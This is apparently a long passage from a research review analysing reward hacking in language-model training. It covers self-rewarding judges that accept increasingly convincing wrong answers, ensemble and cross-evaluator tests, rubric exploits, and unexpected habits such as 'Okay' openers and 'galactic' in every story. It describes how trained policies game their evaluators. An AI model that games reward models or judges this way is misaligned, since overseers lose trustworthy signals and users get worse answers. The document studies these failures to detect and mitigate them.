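This is the clearest evidence that co-adaptation of policy and evaluator does harm of its own, though it comes from one model and one task. Without flipped verdicts, initial agreement was 84.8 per cent, and three rounds of self-rewarding training raised answer quality from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent. With flipped verdicts, the changing judge amplified an existing error but didn't create it. The researchers had chosen the direction of that error, so the result differs from what we would see if a policy and evaluator chose freely between two codes.

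Training can also go wrong without the judge becoming more lenient. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths, using the model's own verdicts and no answer key. After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8 per cent of answers, up from 71.6 per cent, while true accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. In a control run that rewarded matches with the answer key, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

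Zhou then had the original judge, with its weights unchanged, score the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 89 per cent of the later ones, which means the errors themselves had become more convincing. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the later errors, so the writer had not simply learned a convention specific to its own judge.

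A short calculation shows when this kind of inflation is possible. Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The acceptance rate is $At + (1-A)f$, so it exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-A)f - A(1-t) \;\le\; 1-A.$$

The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. With accuracy at about 20 per cent, it could reach 80 points, and training produced a gap of 74. But Zhou deliberately kept accuracy that low by not letting the model reason before it answered. When the models could reason, the gap was between 9 and 13 points. No gap opened on a set of factual questions that the model already answered correctly 89 per cent of the time.

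Repeating the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both writer and judge gave a less uniform result. In three of five runs, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points without any gain in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. Chance clearly affected whether a run learned to exploit the judge, just as it affects which lever self-play agents settle on. But the three runs that learned to do so all changed in the same way, with longer outputs and more accepted errors.

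Qwen's accepted errors became shorter on average, while Gemma's outputs became longer, so more than one style can convince a judge. But the writer and the judge both differed between the two cases, so this comparison can't show that either model could have ended up with the other's style.

### When agreement itself earns the reward

The nearest thing to an arbitrary code comes from majority voting, a different form of self-reward. The model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that this training can collapse because the model learns to put an incorrect but self-consistent answer in the final-answer box.

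Here the structure does match the lever game. The players are the model's separate attempts at a question, and the "evaluator" only counts their votes. If every attempt ends in 7, every attempt earns the full reward, and the same would be true of 12. The shift from right answers to wrong ones is not a convention, because it leaves users worse off. But users have no reason to care whether the wrong answer is 7 or 12, so that choice is arbitrary. It could still be predictable, as the choice of Grand Central Station was, if independent runs all settled on 0 or 1.

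Models rewarded for their own certainty also collapse, but into repetitive text. The repetition carries over to unrelated tasks, whereas after a majority-voting collapse the reasoning before the boxed answer stays mostly well structured. A model can be certain of almost any repeated phrase, so the choice of phrase may be largely arbitrary too.

Very little outside information seems enough to prevent such drift. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on its own answers to questions about its solutions, such as whether a solution was correct. In long runs, accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer on 1 per cent of prompts prevented the collapse. In the lever game, this is like giving one lever a higher reward than the rest.

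Ordinary language may also help keep partners from developing a private code. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested two copies of GPT-3.5 that really were partners. The copies chatted about how to divide a set of books, hats and balls, and in the cooperative version both received the total value of the division. They could have developed a private code, as agents had in some earlier experiments on learned communication. But training raised the average score with human partners from 4.6 to 11.6, nearly as high as the 12.1 that the copies reached with each other. Presumably the copies had little reason to develop a new code because they already shared English.

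After training, the model reached a valid agreement in 91 per cent of games with copies of itself but in only 64 per cent of games with people, and human mistakes explain only part of the difference. Scores with people also began to decline before the tenth and last round. In a strictly competitive version of the game, the copies got better at reaching agreements with each other but not with GPT-4, so a model can overfit to its partner even when the game isn't cooperative.

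### Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

Developers can also keep the reward model separate and retrain it on what the policy has learned to produce. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of responses from the latest policy. The team trained a new, much smaller reward model on those comparisons, then trained a policy against it.

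In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained with every method the team tried. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best.

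Wang and colleagues list "evaluator–policy co-adaptation" among the three causes of reward hacking, and say that policies and evaluators often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. They cite this experiment in support, but its main result suggests the opposite, because the reward models came closer to the gold standard from round to round. New labels from outside the pair corrected the reward model on the outputs the policy had come to produce. The overoptimization that remained might reflect a blind spot that survived retraining, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

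One result does show the kind of lock-in that people associate with conventions. When each round started from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, a policy that had badly overoptimized did not recover, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. If they are right, the policy was stuck with habits that no longer earned high reward, whereas drivers keep to the right because doing so still benefits them.

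In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) update the policy and the reward model together at every training step. A rule-based checker identifies a correct solution to a maths problem, a second language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer, and the reward model is trained to score the correct version higher. With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy dropped from 58 per cent to below 52 at around step 120. With the updated one, accuracy was 58.05 per cent at the end of training. Here too, the policy and the reward model adapt to each other, but the checker limits what they can converge on because it determines which solutions count as correct.

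Retraining the reward model doesn't remove every problem, though. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had discovered and found that penalties written during training still helped.

Joint training can also weaken the training signal when the evaluator is a written scoring rubric. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the policy and the rubric in alternation, and counts how often all the responses to a prompt receive the same score, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. This happened for 24.5 per cent of groups of responses, with no sustained increase during training. In an earlier system that alternated on a fixed schedule, the rate was 27 to 32 per cent up to step 800 and 44 per cent at step 1,000, mostly because every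 response scored high. This looks like a mild form of always-yes collapse, and again the scores move in only one direction, upwards.

One could test directly for a private code by repeating the joint training from several random seeds and having each run's judge score the other runs' policies, a form of cross-play. If the scores fell sharply but the answers were equally good by an outside standard, each pair would have developed its own code. If every judge accepted the other runs' errors, the runs would all have converged on the same weakness.

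## Whether exploits carry over to a second evaluator

In cross-evaluation, an evaluator scores a policy that trained against a different evaluator, as when one run's judge scores another run's policy. It is the counterpart of cross-play. In Hanabi, the SAD agents' cross-play scores showed that most of what they had learned worked only with their own partners. Similarly, if a policy's gains vanish when a second evaluator scores its responses, the policy has learned to produce what the first evaluator in particular rewards.

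A gain that persists under cross-evaluation can still be false, unlike a high cross-play score, because the second evaluator may make the same mistakes as the first. Detecting such a false gain requires a check of true quality.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Suppose training raises a policy's average score by 2.0 points on the evaluator it trains against. An independent evaluator, scoring the same responses on the same scale, records a gain of 1.4. A careful check of true quality records 0.5. Then

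$$\begin{aligned} \text{evaluator-specific error} &= 2.0 - 1.4 = 0.6,\\ \text{shared error} &= 1.4 - 0.5 = 0.9,\\ \text{real improvement} &= 0.5. \end{aligned}$$

The true reward and the shared error enter both evaluators' scores equally, so they cancel in the first subtraction and leave the difference between the two specific errors. Training favours responses that the first evaluator overrates, which drives up that evaluator's specific error. Training never uses the second evaluator's scores, so that evaluator's specific error should stay near zero on average. Any single second evaluator may overrate or underrate the policy's new habits by chance, so averaging over several gives a better estimate.

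Someone with only the two evaluators' scores would know that 0.6 points were illusory. They might take the other 1.4 as real, although nearly two-thirds of it is error that both evaluators share.

The two evaluators' scores must be on a common scale. Otherwise, a second evaluator that ranked every response as the first does, but in units that made every difference 30 per cent smaller, would also record a gain of 1.4, without any disagreement in the rankings. Error specific to one evaluator isn't always harmful. A policy that opens every answer with "Certainly" may lose its bonus under another evaluator, but no user is worse off.

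### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built sets of reward models that differed only in their random seeds, as separate self-play runs can. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times, changing only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding false claims.

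The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 per cent on assistant answers (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models differed more when the team used them to select responses. One picked the best of $n$ responses, and the others scored its pick. The table gives average scores for the largest models.

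| Task | Before selection | Pick scored by the model that chose it | By models with the same pretraining | By models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Assistant answers, best of 32 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

On Reddit summaries, selection raised the score by 2.21 points when the selecting model did the scoring, but by 1.68 points when models from other pretraining runs did, so about a quarter of the gain did not carry over. The loss was between 19 and 26 per cent across these two tasks and all three model sizes. Larger models did no better than small ones. At the largest size, scoring with models that shared the selecting model's pretraining would have revealed only about half of the loss.

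When two reward models from different pretraining runs chose from the same 16 responses, they picked different ones 55 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the task and the size. Random picks would have differed 94 per cent of the time. A different pick isn't necessarily bad, which is how most of the gain could carry over despite such frequent disagreement.

As a policy trained on Reddit summaries with reinforcement learning, pairs of reward models ranked its outputs less and less alike. Agreement fell fastest when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining.

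Nothing about the task favours one seed over another, so the lost quarter is the closest thing to a private convention in this evidence. The loss is much smaller than in Hanabi, where SAD agents lost about nine-tenths of their score when playing with partners from other runs. This comparison is rough because best-of-64 is mild optimization, at about 3.2 nats of KL divergence. The three-quarters that carried over includes both real improvement and shared error, which can't be separated using the reward models' scores.

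### Exploits that every reward model rewarded

If reward models shared no errors, averaging several models would remove most of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, while each member of a pretraining ensemble comes from a different pretraining run. A larger T5 reward model compared the summary each ensemble selected with one from the starting policy.

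When a single reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its pick won 85.3 per cent of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3 per cent with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0 per cent with a pretraining ensemble, which had about a third fewer losses than the single model. On assistant answers, the three win rates were 77.9, 80.5 and 81.6 per cent.

Ensembles also reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not stop it. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, the team weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. The larger model's score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for the policy trained against a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for the policy trained against the average of a pretraining ensemble.

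The team then looked for habits that were far more common in the trained policies than in either the starting policy or the preference data. In the assistant data, about 8 per cent of responses used a particular list format, and annotators had preferred these responses about as often as they had rejected them. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's outputs used the format. This increase occurred with the pretraining ensemble and with three of its five members, so the strength of the preference for it differed between models.

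A very small bonus could have produced this change. If the starting policy used the format about as often as the data did, its use rose from 8 to 50 per cent, which multiplies the odds by 11.5. With the penalty strength of 0.05 used here, the exponential formula requires a bonus of only 0.12 points for that increase. This corresponds to annotators choosing the list 53 per cent of the time, a preference that would be very hard to see in the data.

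When the model was trained against the ensemble, its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. Every member of the ensemble gave longer summaries higher scores. Preferred summaries in the preference data were slightly longer and copied slightly more, but training exaggerated both tendencies.

On news articles, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers under every ensemble member. This makes sense because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer to get wrong. Ensembles helped only a little on this task, and the kind of ensemble made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models led policies to the same simple strategy.

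They attribute these failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. An ensemble's members usually disagree about close calls, so their disagreement is a useful warning in those cases. But reinforcement learning can push a policy far from the data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong score.

The experiment therefore partly supports both explanations of reward hacking. Changing only a seed altered which response won and removed up to a quarter of the gain, as the private-convention explanation predicts. But lists, long summaries and missing numbers got high scores from reward models that had never influenced one another's training, as the shared-error explanation predicts.

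### A more favourable result for ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments, they randomly flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five members with the same pretraining and data but different fine-tuning seeds.

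They compared three ways of combining the members' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose four members give a bad response 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a good response 1.5. The bad response has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, but the good response scores higher under the other two rules. Its lowest score is 1.5, compared with 1 for the bad response. The bad response's scores have a variance of 4, so subtracting half the variance reduces its score to 0, while the good response stays at 1.5. But if all five members gave the bad response 6 points, it would score higher under every rule.

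In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules led to no overoptimization, but averaging did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. For 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

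The gold model probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. It produced the training labels and also did the final evaluation, so if it scored lists higher, lists counted as true quality. Labels were flipped at random, so the errors favoured no particular feature. Human annotators, however, can share a bias, and Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons for two of their three tasks. On those tasks, they also found little difference between rules for combining scores, and the plain average was the best or close to it.

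Coste and colleagues searched far more responses than Eisenstein and colleagues, so how much each team optimized can't explain why the two papers' best-of-n results differ. The amount of optimization may matter in reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps and Eisenstein and colleagues for 20,000. A shorter run may end before the policy finds the exploits that a longer run would reach.

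Later results with language models as judges are closer to the less optimistic conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested training against several judges at once. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but in long runs accuracy still fell as the reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the answer was wrong.

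Afrin and Shihab estimate that averaging four evaluators in one test reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. In another test, on maths problems, an ensemble of five evaluators picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than its individual members did, and its scores overstated the quality of its picks by less. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so this result is weak evidence about stronger policies.

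A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain both the successes and the failures. It shows that gains carry over to the true reward if the reward model's error is small on average over the starting policy's responses. Averaging scores across evaluators reduces only the part of that error that is specific to each evaluator.

### Cross-evaluation with current language models

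Many recent experiments use a language model to judge answers against a written rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the judge decided which ones an answer met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same criteria.

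At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the policy's newly credited criteria all three panel members judged undeserving of credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

The rejected credit may not all be error specific to one evaluator, because a stronger judge also rejects mistakes that most weaker judges share. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake, about a third of cases, was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. A policy that learned to exploit this mistake in GPT-4o-mini would presumably earn some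 undeserved credit from GPT-OSS-120B too. Measuring how much of a gain is specific to one evaluator therefore requires a second evaluator of similar quality, like the T5 reward models that differed only in their seeds.

The rubric itself can also contain an error, which then affects every judge that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's answers to medical questions from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so adding material usually raised the score.

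*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical advice by keeping the same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and changing the criteria. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on rubrics, its score on criteria written for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

In the paper, two judges also compared answers without a rubric. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94 per cent. On science questions, the figures were 1 per cent and 90 per cent. Depending on the judge, someone who used only one would have concluded that training in science had worked almost perfectly or that it had made most answers worse.

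Gains sometimes persist when a different judge grades the answers. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model learned to retrieve information under a rubric based on expert advice. The gains remained when two judges from different model families graded its answers without seeing the rubric. Both judges had a reference answer for comparison, which limits how much a shared bias toward some style could affect the grades but doesn't rule it out.

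### How independent the second evaluator is

The larger T5 model in *Helping or Herding?* was not independent of the smaller ones because it had learned from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. The ensembles also did better under PaLM 2, but this evaluation showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

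Training a second evaluator on separate data may not be enough to make it independent either. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on different parts of a preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure the results. The models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two models shared their pretraining, so the gap between their scores probably understated how much the policy exploited the one used in training. Similarly, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a smaller decline on the physicians' criteria than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

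When the evaluators are closely related, more of the error looks shared. In the worked example, a closely related second evaluator might record a gain of 1.7 instead of 1.4. The specific error would then appear to be 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the shared error 1.2 instead of 0.9.

Some researchers measure reward hacking by the growing gap between two judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* scores the policy every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove the divergence, because it only shifts that judge's curve by a constant. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every response, but a bias towards length adds more as the policy's answers grow. If both judges overrate length equally, their curves rise together and the gap doesn't grow.

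*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines reward hacking as growth in the training judge's average bias, whether or not another judge shares it. In the worked example, 1.5 points count as hacking under this definition, while the gap between the two evaluators is only 0.6. The broader definition is closer to what designers care about, but applying it requires a measure of true quality.

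Such a measure is hard to find for open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab tried using two judges from different model families to measure true quality. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one judge scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other. An estimate of shared error on open-ended prompts would therefore depend heavily on which judge was used to measure true quality.

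People are the usual alternative, but they can share an evaluator's bias. If the human raters in the worked example overrated the policy's new style by 0.3 points, they would report an improvement of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the shared error would appear to be only 0.6. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o update before its launch may have made this kind of mistake.

*SeekJudge* (2026) studies agents that operate computer applications, and compares how often a reward model and a rule-based test pass their attempts. Over 75 training steps, the part of the rise in the reward model's pass rate that the rule-based test did not confirm averaged 25.0 points for a reward model called CUAJudge, 4.2 for the paper's own SeekJudge, and 2.9 for OS-Themis. Even for OS-Themis, this was more than a third of the total rise of 7.9 points. Because the rules stand in for the true reward, these figures combine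 errors specific to one reward model with errors that the reward models share. Separating the two would require scoring each policy with the other two reward models as well.

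## Exploited features that nobody would have predicted

Most of the evidence for predictable exploits comes from tests of features that researchers had already thought of. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features in advance, and Fein and colleagues looked mainly for known biases such as length and overconfidence. A test for length bias can't reveal that a reward model favours stories containing the word "galactic". If researchers mostly test for the exploits they expect, they will mostly find predictable ones, however many others exist.

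Cross-evaluation doesn't remove this selection effect, because it shows whether evaluators share an exploit, not whether anyone could have predicted it. Eisenstein and colleagues instead looked for whatever had become more common during training. Some of what they found, such as news summaries with fewer numbers, is easy to explain afterwards, but few people would have predicted it.

### Three grades of predictability

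How predictable an exploit is depends on what a tester has to see before naming it.

- Some exploits are predictable for most evaluators, so a tester can name them without having seen the evaluator. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, starts from a predefined list of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Others are predictable only after someone has measured the particular evaluator. Wordiness is partly like this, since some reward models favour it and others penalize it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for such biases in 50 pairs of responses. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagrees with people about the pair and the bias also passes a test that changes the responses and scores them again.
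- The rest become visible only once someone has trained a policy against the evaluator. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) does this deliberately, by training a "hacker" policy against a frozen reward model to discover its exploits.

Measuring an evaluator on existing responses can easily miss a feature that training later makes common. Suppose 1 per cent of the starting policy's replies open with "Okay". Then in about 2 per cent of random pairs, exactly one reply opens that way, so a sample of 50 pairs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such pair. A single such pair would still be weak evidence of how the evaluator treats the opening.

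### "Okay" and "galactic"

Baldo and colleagues provide the best evidence for exploits of the last kind. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. For each task, they fitted a separate reward model to human preferences, which for counselling came from clinical psychologists. They used an external benchmark as a proxy for the true reward. In the counselling benchmark, MindEval, one language model plays the patient over ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

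On both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. The table also shows runs with evolving penalties, the paper's own method.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

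Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 per cent. Nearly all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Under the exponential formula with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward bonus of half a point is enough to raise a habit's frequency from 1 to 60 per cent.

Before writing a story, the policy produces a passage of reasoning that the reward model does not score. The share of these passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent. Baldo and colleagues suggest that patterns rewarded in a response can carry over to the reasoning that precedes it. Measuring the reward model alone could not have revealed this change.

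The evolving penalties work as follows. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for bad habits among the higher-scoring ones, and adds at most one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

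With this method, "Okay" spread just as it had without it until step 47, when a penalty for conversational filler, which gives "Okay, so" as an example, joined the list. The method didn't predict the exploit, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't act before a habit appears. By the end of training, replies showed on average more than four of the 20 listed habits in the run without penalties and fewer than two in the run with them.

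The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores could have reflected its own preferences. Two other judge models rated the same conversations, and the gaps between the two runs were at least as large. However, all three judges are language models and may share a bias.

About half of the decline in counselling came from one criterion, which covers natural wording and avoiding repeated or formulaic phrases. Clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 at the best checkpoint to an average of 3.54 late in training. The paper reports no test that adds the word "Okay" to an otherwise identical reply, so it is unclear whether the reward model gave higher scores for the word itself or for something that tended to accompany it.

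### What came back after retraining

Once researchers know the exploits, they can try to train them out of the reward model. Baldo and colleagues took high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty and paired each with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model. The new model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61 per cent, compared with 78.48 per cent for the old one. When they trained a policy against the new model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

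They describe the exploits in this second run as mostly different, but their two lists of penalties overlap considerably.

| Habit | Listed for original reward model | Listed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions in one reply | Yes | Yes |
| A menu of options to choose from | Yes | Yes |
| Restating the patient's words at length | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining why a technique works | Yes | Yes |
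| Opening with filler such as "Okay" | Yes | No |
| Hedging before a question or observation | Yes | No |
| Dashes between nearly every clause | Yes | No |
| Curt closings such as "Night." | No | Yes |
| Asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it | No | Yes |

By a rough count, six of the 15 new penalties each describe one of the four recurring habits, and about four others loosely match items in the first list. The recurring habits exaggerate things that counsellors do anyway. Psychologists probably preferred replies that asked a question or reflected the patient's words, and their original comparisons were still in the training data. Someone who knew the task could have guessed at least some of these habits.

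The curt closings may also have a predictable cause. Fourteen of the original 20 penalties mention extra length or padding, so the corrective pairs probably taught the new reward model to favour shorter replies, perhaps too strongly. Fein and colleagues suspect that the developers of newer reward models also overcorrected.

In the counselling run, two of the penalties were for hedging that appeared in higher-scoring replies. A forecaster would naturally have predicted the opposite, that training makes a policy hedge less, because all five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues tended to score hedged answers lower. The difference might arise because a tentative remark about someone's feelings serves a different purpose from doubt about a fact.

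The lists probably make the exploits look more predictable than they were. The instructions for finding penalties gave length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openings and templated structure as typical patterns, so the model was more likely to report those. If a habit isn't on a list, that is also weak evidence that the policy lacked it. The paper reports one run per condition, so it can't show whether a second policy trained against the original reward model would also have settled on "Okay".

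### Biases that researchers planted

Researchers who build a bias into an evaluator know exactly what it rewards, but they still don't know how it will affect training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes eight such experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One judge scored responses normally, and another added half a point whenever a response had the feature that the bias favored. The four features were particular wording (such as "empower" in one task and "feel free" in the other), a friendly closing tone, a rigid format, and praise of the response itself.

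The policy learned to exploit the planted bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, defined as when both the extra reward and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses had passed set thresholds.

| Planted bias | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 116 | 91 |
| Tone | Not exploited | 68 |
| Format | 301 | Not exploited |
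| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Every feature earned the same bonus, so knowing what the evaluator rewarded was not enough to predict when or whether the policy would learn to exploit it. The paper suggests the two unexploited features were too rare in their tasks for the policy to discover. This fits the exponential formula, under which a bonus does little to increase a feature the policy almost never produces.

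The paper also relates the timing to how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise appearing in a successful answer were only a little over half the odds of it appearing in an unsuccessful one, and the policy exploited it last. For the three biases the policy exploited earliest, the two odds were about equal. Features that accompany good answers presumably spread with them at first. But there were only six runs, and the pattern is loose. The format bias had an odds ratio of 0.86, and the policy began exploiting it at step 301. The wording bias in medical questions had a similar ratio, 0.91, but exploitation began at step 91.

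An exploit can develop even when every reward is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on problems with the options shuffled.

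After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, roughly what guessing would give. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67 per cent right. Some models still did the maths and then ignored the result. One correctly calculated that two prices differed by 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A.

Every reward was correct, so checking them for mistakes would not have revealed this problem. It was also hard to predict which models would take the shortcut. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy dropped from 82 to 31 per cent, while larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. The speed and strength of the shift also varied between random seeds. Mishra and colleagues conclude that susceptibility has to be measured during training and can't be inferred from a model's initial accuracy.

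Another 200 steps of training with shuffled options repaired some models better than others. Two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 per cent of general-knowledge questions, so a learned habit can persist after training stops rewarding it. This test had only 50 questions.

The researchers chose the exploitable feature in these experiments, so the results can't show which features an ordinary reward model would favour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) has the same limitation, because it used a model trained on invented reward-model quirks.

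Researchers can predict when a policy will start using a known exploit once they have observed other training runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on coding tasks with two known loopholes to predict the step at which at least half of a policy's attempts would use a loophole. The policy's rate of cheating before training wasn't enough to predict that step, and the step varied between runs with the same settings.

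A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model was used to predict when an exploit would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups. Its median prediction was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5 per cent, because individual runs vary so much. This weakens the claim that training is inherently unpredictable. But the simulator needs a detector for the exploit, so it could not have predicted when "Okay" would take over until someone had noticed that exploit.

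### Predictability and payoff

The table below sorts the examples by two of the earlier meanings of "arbitrary": equal payoffs and unpredictability. "Payoff" means the true payoff, not the evaluator's score.

| | Predictable to an informed outsider | Not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives about equally good | Meeting at Grand Central Station | Driving on the left or the right; one reply opening with "Okay" |
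| Alternatives not equally good | Padding; flattery | Most replies opening with "Okay"; "galactic" in nearly every story |

Padding is a predictable exploit because any competent tester would check for it, although testers sometimes have to measure whether the reward model favors or penalizes it. An outsider who knows nothing about a country's history could not predict which side of the road people drive on there.

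The lower right-hand cell matters most for the comparison with conventions. An exploit can be strange without being an arbitrary code between the policy and its evaluator. For example, "galactic" is a surprising word to find in a story about a family dinner, but it probably also makes the story worse. Baldo and colleagues therefore have a strong case that testers cannot list exploits in advance, but a much weaker one that exploits are conventions.

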